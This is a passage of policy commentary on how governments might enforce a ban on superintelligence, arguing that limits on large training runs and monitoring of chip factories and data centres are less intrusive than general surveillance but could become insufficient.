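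The objection about surveillance is partly right. A ban on superintelligence can't rely on a test that detects superintelligence, because by then somebody would have built it. Governments would have to forbid something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or fully automated AI research, and would face the same problems with hidden chips and algorithms as under a pacing agreement. But monitoring chip factories and large data centres is far less intrusive than watching everybody's computers, and it might be enough for some years. The ban would become more intrusive if developers learned to build dangerous systems with ordinary equipment. Since the statement sets no date by which scientists must agree or the public must be persuaded, a government that took it seriously would have to plan for that possibility from the start.
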